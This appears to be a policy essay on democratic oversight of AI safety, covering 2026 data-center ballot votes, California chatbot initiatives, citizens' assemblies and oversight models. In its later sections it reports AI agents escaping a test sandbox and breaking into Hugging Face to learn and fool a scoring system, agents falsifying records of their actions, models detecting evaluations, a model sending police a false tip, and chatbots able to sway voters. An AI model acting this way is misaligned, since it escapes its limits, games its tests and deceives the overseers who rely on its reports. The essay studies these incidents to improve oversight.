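In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), the economist John Matsusaka tested whether ballot measures usually bring policy closer to what people want, which individual cases can't show. He took ten prominent yes-or-no issues and checked whether each of the 50 American states had the policy that most of its residents preferred. State policy matched the majority's preference 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The majority was 18 to 19% more likely to get its way in states that allow initiatives.

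Initiatives may not be the cause, because many of the states that allow them are in the West and differ from other states in ways that are sometimes hard to measure. Lax and Phillips found that, besides salience, the largest influences on congruence were term limits and how professional the legislature was. Matsusaka also chose issues on which most people had an opinion, so his result gives some support to a ballot on requiring developers to test their models, which large majorities already favour, but much less to one on the computation threshold.

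### What the data-center votes decided

AI-related disputes on American ballots in 2026 were mainly about land and electricity. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) divides the 40 local contests that went against data centers on 3 November into measures that voters approved and measures they rejected.

| Voters approved | Number | Voters rejected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
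| Full bans | 5 | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Partial bans | 12 | Rezoning of land for industry | 4 |
| Six-month halts | 3 | Permission to build on a particular site | 1 |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Terms for a deal with a developer | 1 |
| A public vote on large projects | 2 | | |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | | |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | | |

Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, and all four rezonings were in Wilmington, Ohio, next to the same proposed campus, so the total slightly overstates the movement's breadth. But the margins were often wide. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* reports support for restrictions ranging from 53% in Sprigg to 87% in Perry. Voters also removed three city commissioners in Piqua and the mayor in Urbana.

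None of these measures concerns what an AI model can do. Local governments control zoning, and they usually use it to limit a building's size, site, water or electricity. A city can refuse to host the computers that train a model, but it has no similar power over how the developer tests the model. The results will also affect future projects more than current ones. WVXU expects projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

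Yet many of these voters adopted a technical threshold. The Ohio bans typically cover data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, while Urbana's applies above 7.5. National Law Review reports that critics say such limits lack a clear technical basis, are hard to measure and rely on outdated figures for the average data center. A coalition of lawyers and residents helped draft the measures, and voters could accept or reject the number but not change it. A limit in a city charter is also harder to change than an ordinary local law. A computation threshold for AI passed by ballot would have all these problems, and would probably go out of date sooner.

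The bans may even benefit some of the industry. National Law Review points out that existing data centers will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, but here the restriction came from the industry's opponents.

### The California measure that voters never saw

California came closest to a statewide vote on AI products. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other large technology groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

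Common Sense's founder, James Steyer, then filed an initiative with similar provisions. OpenAI responded in December with its own, which Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* describes as largely repeating existing law. Under both initiatives, the measure with more yes votes would win.

A mild ballot measure can defeat a strict one even if most voters prefer the strict one. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want the strict measure but vote for both, because they prefer either to nothing. Another 15 find the strict measure excessive and vote only for the mild one. Both pass, but the mild measure prevails because it has more yes votes, 70 to 55. Critics accused OpenAI of filing its measure to block stronger protections, and Common Sense had good reason to take the threat seriously.

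In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. Steyer said he didn't want to "confuse voters with competing measures", according to Common Sense Media. The merged initiative would have required chatbot providers to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and pay for annual independent audits. It dropped his proposals to keep smartphones out of schools and minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

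The merger also changed who could act against a company. According to the California Secretary of State's summary, Steyer's original would have authorised new monetary awards in lawsuits over actual harm to children. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) describes the merged version as giving enforcement to the state's justice department, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful ones. Fines of that size matter little to OpenAI unless there are a great many violations.

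Other advocates objected to both the agreement's terms and how it was negotiated. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had worked with him on legislation. Two of those groups argued that the measure's focus on "severe harms" would leave out much of the emotional distress that chatbots can cause. If voters approved it, any later change would need support from two-thirds of the legislature. The groups feared this would protect the companies from stronger rules when new dangers appeared.

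The measure never went to a vote. It needed 546,651 valid signatures and had to qualify by 25 June to appear on the November ballot. On 21 August, Hackeling (2026), in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26219*, notified counties that the petition had failed because its supporters had filed too few signatures.

Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* relays a report that OpenAI would commit at least $10 million, or about $18 for each required signature. The sponsors more probably lost interest in the petition because they expected the legislature to act. Steyer had said from the beginning that he would use either the ballot or the legislature.

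Newsom signed the legislature's version, Adam's Law, on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law requires independent child-safety audits, as the initiative would have. It is the first in the country to do so, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

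Companies helped to shape this law too. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the talks, and that Anthropic avoided the law's requirements because the company doesn't allow users under 18. But the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harm to users' mental health, which is close to what critics thought the initiative lacked. A bargain between one company and one advocacy group seems to have produced weaker protection than a legislature dealing with five companies, though a single case can't establish that this is the usual result.

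The initiative probably influenced the legislature by making a popular vote possible, although nobody can say how much. Such bargaining is common in California, where sponsors can withdraw a measure even after officials have verified the signatures. Ballotpedia reports that sponsors withdrew six measures by the June deadline after striking deals. Voters' power to pass a law gives sponsors something to bargain with, but voters don't choose the sponsors or approve the deals.

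Companies can win when they put their own measure on the ballot. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. It passed with 59% of the vote, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths vote to change it.

Two other Californian proposals were closer to AI safety policy. One would have created an AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise to regulate companies that develop advanced AI (California Secretary of State, 2026). Its sponsor withdrew it three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*). The other would have set up a seven-member board to oversee nonprofit research organisations that turn into businesses, and the resulting businesses. Such organisations would have needed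 the board's approval before materially expanding the capabilities of advanced AI. This proposal failed in August for lack of signatures. Both proposals would have asked voters to create another specialist body, so even the advocates of a popular vote on AI safety wanted to leave technical decisions to appointed experts.

### Assemblies on reactors and AI

South Korea used a citizens' assembly to make a decision similar to the one Austria made by referendum. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but construction was well under way when he took office in 2017. His government stopped work and appointed a committee to organise a deliberation. The 471 citizens who completed it read material from both sides, questioned experts and met for a final weekend.

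Before the deliberation, 36.6% of participants wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them, but 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The government resumed construction and kept its policy of gradual reduction. Participants evidently treated these as separate questions, much as Swiss voters had distinguished between new and old plants. The result had weight partly because the president had promised in advance to respect it, and he did so even though it went against his own promise to voters.

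Assemblies on AI have usually had less power. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends. The residents wanted people to stay in control of important decisions, clear information about when AI is in use, and better education about it. The government passed on their views as advice for the EU's future priorities. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting, so the residents had no real chance to change it. Later EU rules are hard to trace to their work.

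Taiwan's assembly, which met online in March 2024, had more visible results. The digital ministry invited people by text message and selected about 450 to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. The public was already angry about the scams, and ministers wanted a law, so the assembly may have done more to speed up the decision than to change it. It also had a narrow question whose answers legislators could write directly into a bill.

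Companies have run most of the experiments in public input on how AI models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used a lightly edited version of these principles to train a research model, and later used one clause to train a model that it released. Most public consultations have less demonstrable effect than this, but Anthropic chose the subject and decided which clause to keep.

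In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a group of companies including Meta and Microsoft held a forum on AI agents with about 500 people in the US and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than making medical or financial decisions, and wanted people to approve important actions. This is sensible guidance for product designers, but it offers little help in deciding how a government should test for dangerous abilities, which the organisers didn't ask about. None of these processes required a company to change a decision about releasing a model.

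If a government let it, an assembly could decide how much delay is acceptable for a given cut in risk. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an assembly's authority could last for a fixed period or end when a model passes a particular benchmark. One group could therefore make the decision knowing that another would reconsider it in two years, which suits AI better than a charter amendment does.

### What a yes-or-no vote can settle

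A vote works best when the alternatives are clear and people can see whether the government has obeyed. The Zwentendorf vote met both conditions. A vote on whether developers must test frontier models before release would offer fairly clear alternatives, but officials could satisfy the wording with very weak tests. Voters could also decide whether to create a regulator, or whether developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Most people can judge what a numerical deadline like this means and later check whether a company met it.

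A vote is a poor way to find the right computation threshold. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal partly explained why in the 1970s. Suppose strictness again runs from 0 to 10, existing law is at 1, and the voter in the middle wants 5. She prefers anything between 1 and 9 to the existing law. A campaign group could therefore pass a measure at 8.5, or a company one at 1.5, with the same voters. More options would give the drafters less power, but Sweden's experience suggests they would also give politicians more ways to interpret the result.

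Some decisions don't suit a ballot. Officials may have to judge within a month whether a newly discovered ability makes a model dangerous, and no campaign could be ready in time. Voters also can't usefully decide on a classified threshold like the American one, though they could decide whether to keep it secret if American law allowed a national vote.

The time each method takes depends more on the procedure than on how difficult the question is:

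| Process | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean assembly on two reactors | Committee's appointment to recommendation | 3 months |
| Austrian referendum | Parliament's law to popular vote | 4 months |
| Taiwanese assembly on fraudulent advertisements | Assembly to new law | 4 months |
| Wilmington's votes on data-center land | Rezoning to reversal | 9 months |
| California's merged initiative, had it qualified | Announcement to election | 10 months |
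| Swiss proposal for a 45-year limit on reactors | Filing of signatures to popular vote | 4 years |

These periods don't include the years spent building the Austrian plant before the vote, or the work South Korea's government still had to do to carry out the recommendation. Even so, an assembly can plausibly keep up with a technical dispute if officials are willing to convene it, while a Swiss initiative on a particular AI threshold might reach voters after developers had changed how they train their models. Swiss voters also tend to get another chance to decide. They voted on nuclear power at least five times between 1990 and 2017, and several of those votes corrected or refined an earlier one. Repeated votes are useful only where a wrong decision leaves time for the next vote.

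## What sets AI safety apart from other policy left to experts

Few supporters of democracy think voters should set interest rates or approve medicines. They can accept expert control of these subjects partly because outsiders can check the results. In the UK, an elected minister sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the national statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. Medicines agencies require clinical trials, and the US agency often has outside experts question companies in public.

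AI safety policy is harder for the public to check than either of these. It may also be harder to check than nuclear weapons policy, but that is less clear.

| | Monetary policy | Medicines | Nuclear weapons | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly public bodies | Companies, which must give trial results to the regulator | The government | Mostly the developers |
| What stays secret | Discussions, for a few years | Trade secrets and patients' records | Designs and plans, often for decades | Dangerous test results, and whatever else developers or officials withhold |
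| Pace of change | The target can last for decades | Trials take years | Weapons serve for decades | New models arrive every few months |
| How failure shows | In monthly figures | Gradually, among patients | In accidents and false alarms, or a war | In small incidents, or a catastrophe |
| Dependence on firms | Low | Firms pay fees | Contractors work for the state | Firms supply access, expertise and the models |

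### Evidence and secrecy

Drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, and some have taken advantage of it. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. The comparison was possible because companies had to give the agency all the results.

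The nearest AI equivalent of a clinical trial is an evaluation before release. Neither British law nor US federal law requires developers to register evaluations in advance or report every result, so a developer that tested a model's hacking ability five times could show officials only the most reassuring run.

It is also hard to find an equivalent in AI safety to the FDA's advisory committees. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its 11 advisers had endorsed the evidence that the drug worked. The agency couldn't hide the disagreement because the committee had met in public. Three advisers resigned, and Congress investigated. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but it has no duty to question developers in public.

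Rost rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability, higher than the arrangements for frontier models. Most of those devices do one narrow task, and the agency's reviewers can still judge how well they do it. He argues that disclosure may not be enough for frontier models, because recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

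An AI evaluation might produce information an attacker could use, which drug trials rarely do. A full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen, for example, would itself be dangerous. AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect. This is a reason to keep the content of some tests secret, but not to hide whether a test took place, who ordered it or whether the developer cooperated.

### Speed and failure

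An overworked agency can delay the release of a new drug, but not of a frontier AI model. The FDA aims to review most new drugs in about ten months, and companies can't sell them in the meantime. American officials get up to 30 days with a frontier model, if the developer agrees. The November bill would make these reviews compulsory, but it would still let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk.

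Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Central banks also have to act faster than any legislature can, but legislators can set the goal and leave the rest to the bank. They can't easily do the same for AI safety until they have a measurable goal, which was the hardest of Tucker's conditions to meet.

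*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a developer produced a model every three months and evaluators needed four months to check each one, the evaluators would fall one model further behind every year. These two numbers are probably the closest AI policy could soon get to a published inflation rate. But they wouldn't measure how dangerous the systems are, and a developer could improve its figures by making the checks less thorough.

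Failures of monetary policy show up in prices. Failures of medicines regulation take longer to find, but they usually leave evidence. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no such deaths. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will die, and researchers have a reasonable chance of noticing. A failure of AI safety policy that led to an engineered pandemic might not leave this kind of evidence.

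Nuclear regulators have the same problem with reactors, so they study near misses. When equipment fails at an American plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may estimate how likely the failure was to lead to core damage. It keeps a record of cases in which that probability was at least one in a million.

AI has near misses to study as well. By May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes federal guidance from October that asks developers to voluntarily share near misses with three agencies. After a few years, these reports could show which controls keep failing. The reports would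 help more against a gradual loss of control than against a terrorist who needs a model's help only once.

### Dependence on the firms

Companies' fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and critics think this makes the agency too accommodating. But the FDA can refuse a drug, and it doesn't need the company's goodwill to see the trial results. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but the government owns both the laboratories and the weapons.

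Governments depend on AI developers for access to models and for much of the expertise to judge them. They are also becoming the developers' customers. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that officials who hand work to AI may lose the skills needed to take it back. In their British survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, people who read about AI making public services more efficient trusted government more but felt they had less control. A safety agency could face the same difficulty if it used one of a developer's models to check the others.

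### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability, the company's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The case is a good test of fire-alarm oversight because the victim raised the alarm quickly.

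| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack's peak ended |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff see agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 8 |
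| 23 July | Two House members introduce a bill | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 44 |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 79 |
| 26 November | The House bill is still in committee | 136 |

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company told law enforcement and the public. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, and it found evidence against its own agents three days later.

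OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings in May and June. Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI's report supports part of this, since staff knew about some unauthorised behaviour, but it indicates that they didn't know about the break-in while it was happening.

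Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment from the company for the work. The researchers corrected the usual explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. The agents had already found a way to produce answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so they could fool it.

But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't establish when the company first knew about the unauthorised behaviour, which was one of Hawley's main questions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his complaint that they also couldn't query the model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. METR considered this small-scale,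 but investigators rarely face this problem in other fields such as drug regulation, where the product can't alter its own trial data.

Security concerns explain only some of the gaps in what OpenAI disclosed. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical than the one by Hugging Face, the victim, which included code and evidence from its own systems. If Hugging Face could publish that much, OpenAI could probably have published more, although details of an unreleased model may need more protection.

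### Whether the alarm worked

The disclosure quickly got legislators' attention and led at least one rival to look for similar problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Routine inspections might well have missed them. If each incident appeared in one transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have a 97% chance of finding none of the four.

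However, Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, and a small hospital would probably have done much worse. Hugging Face is an AI company, and it used AI to detect and analyse the attack. Even so, the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a model it could run on its own computers.

Other victims learned of incidents from the developer, as the Australian government did with the Medicare breach. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI might still have found it, but it would have had much more freedom to decide whom to tell.

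The speed of the first bill was also a little misleading, because the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill's sponsors had written it five weeks before the detailed reports came out, so they may have acted before they had the evidence.

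At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure of incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, but the senators did not agree on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

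Officials outside Congress did more to compel evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. In October the New York City Council took sworn testimony from representatives of four developers, although a fifth, SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena (dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026)). Neither the Alabama subpoena nor the council hearing is a substitute for a technical investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and examine the models itself.

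The alarm therefore led to an inquiry, but legislators still depended largely on OpenAI to learn why the attack had happened. The theory of fire alarms assumes that someone who complains can also show legislators what went wrong. Hugging Face could show them the damage, but it couldn't show them the months of warnings inside another company.

### A product that can argue its own case

Drug companies can advertise, but an AI company's chatbot can itself talk to millions of voters, one at a time, about AI regulation. Researchers have found in several experiments that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political views.

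Researchers who study delegation usually take voters' aims as given and ask whether officials follow them. If AI developers' products can change those aims, policy could match public opinion and still reflect what developers want.

These experiments don't show that any developer has tried this, and a view someone expresses just after a conversation may not affect how they vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Chatbots may have just as little effect in elections where most voters already know which party they support. Votes on ballot measures about unfamiliar subjects are probably easier to influence, since voters can't rely on party loyalty.

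Suppose a measure requiring strict tests leads by 52% to 48%, and 30% of voters on each side ask a chatbot about it. To defeat the measure, the chatbot would have to change the minds of about 13% of the supporters who asked, assuming it changed no opponents' minds. That is a lot for one conversation, but not obviously impossible.

Newspaper owners and broadcasters have also used their products to influence the laws that apply to them. But rivals could read a newspaper's editorials and answer them, whereas other people can't see a chatbot's conversations with each voter, and the developer keeps the records. Researchers can partly get around this by asking the same political questions thousands of times and publishing the answers, as long as the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to each user.

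### The precedent of nuclear secrecy

A sceptic could fairly say that democracies have dealt with all five features in the table before, and that nuclear weapons were worse. Dahl had good reason to choose them as his hard case. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling Parliament or most of the Cabinet. Parliament learned of it in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question. In the 1970s, Conservative and Labour governments hid a missile upgrade called Chevaline, which cost about £1 billion, and ministers revealed it only in 1980. By contrast, anyone could read three technical accounts of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it peaked.

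Regulation of other industries was weak at first, too. Until 1938, American companies could sell a medicine without first showing that it was safe. The law changed after one medicine killed more than 100 people, but it didn't require proof that medicines worked until 1962. Rost acknowledges that his comparison can't separate the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI from the immaturity of the institutions that do it. AISI was less than three years old at the time of the Hugging Face attack. In 20 years, AI oversight may look much more like medicines regulation.

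This is a strong reply to the claim that AI is beyond democratic control, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is harder to control than most subjects. Nuclear secrets belonged to governments, so a new prime minister could open the files the day she took office. She can't open an AI developer's files unless a law gives her access, and a British prime minister would have particular trouble with an American company. Nuclear weapons also changed slowly. The submarines that carried Chevaline stayed in service into the 1990s, so voters who learned about it in 1980 could still argue about something that existed. A developer may have replaced a frontier model twice by the time voters learn about its failures.

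AI safety policy is more visible than nuclear policy was at its most secretive, but in some ways harder for a government to control.

### Remedies for secrecy

The United States tried giving legislators **confidential access** to nuclear information. From 1946, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and the law required officials to keep it fully and currently informed. The committee had more power over its subject than almost any other, but it also became a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Members who see secrets that their colleagues can't are hard to contradict, even when they have become too close to the industry.

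Access to classified information also does little good without expert staff. After a secret briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president that he couldn't evaluate what he had heard, because he wasn't a technician or a lawyer and couldn't consult anyone. A legislator looking at the classified American testing threshold would have a similar problem unless a few technical advisers were also cleared to see it.

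Congress hasn't agreed on who would get such access. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A new bipartisan caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members after incidents (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus can't subpoena anyone, so developers would choose what to share.

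Delayed publication would eventually let everyone else see the evidence. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details, and an AI institute could treat a model's hacking abilities similarly. Some biological results might have to stay secret for much longer, because there may be no fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that anyone who withholds information should give a reason and a time limit, and should never hide that a record exists. This seems right for most evaluations and would have few drawbacks.

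The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that after officials learned in 1993 that the public would read the transcripts, they prepared more thoroughly, but less experienced members also became more reluctant to disagree. The paper concluded that the benefit was probably larger than the harm. Five years would be too long for AI, since most of the officials might have left and the models would be obsolete. A delay of six months to a year would allow time for many security fixes and still give voters the information before the next election.

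Publication can also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A California court already had a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack before it by the end of September. US aviation law partly addresses this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but people suing for damages can't use its conclusions and have to prove their case without them.

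Rosenbacke and colleagues also want **named decision-makers**. Before a consequential decision, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary naming the person who decided, but objectors' names would stay confidential. Such a record for the 27 June alert would show who had the authority to stop the evaluation and what they knew when they let it continue.

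A company could blame a junior employee who happened to be on call. The proposal tries to prevent this by making a senior person responsible for each decision, and by judging the decision on what that person knew rather than on how it turned out. Knowing who made a decision is also of little use without knowing the reasons. The public knows that the NSA's director sets the American testing threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether he set it well.

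Evaluators who report to the legislature would address the main weakness in the Hugging Face case, which was that OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General is a good model. This officer of the House of Commons leads the National Audit Office and has a legal right to government records. Parliament would have to extend that kind of right to developers' records. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the three investigators at OpenAI had six days.

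In the US, these evaluators could inspect and publish but probably couldn't stop anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove. The power to halt a test would have to stay with an agency under the president, or with the developer. But evaluators with permanent access might have seen the June alert two weeks before the attack, asked why the evaluation was still running, and told a committee if they didn't get a good answer.
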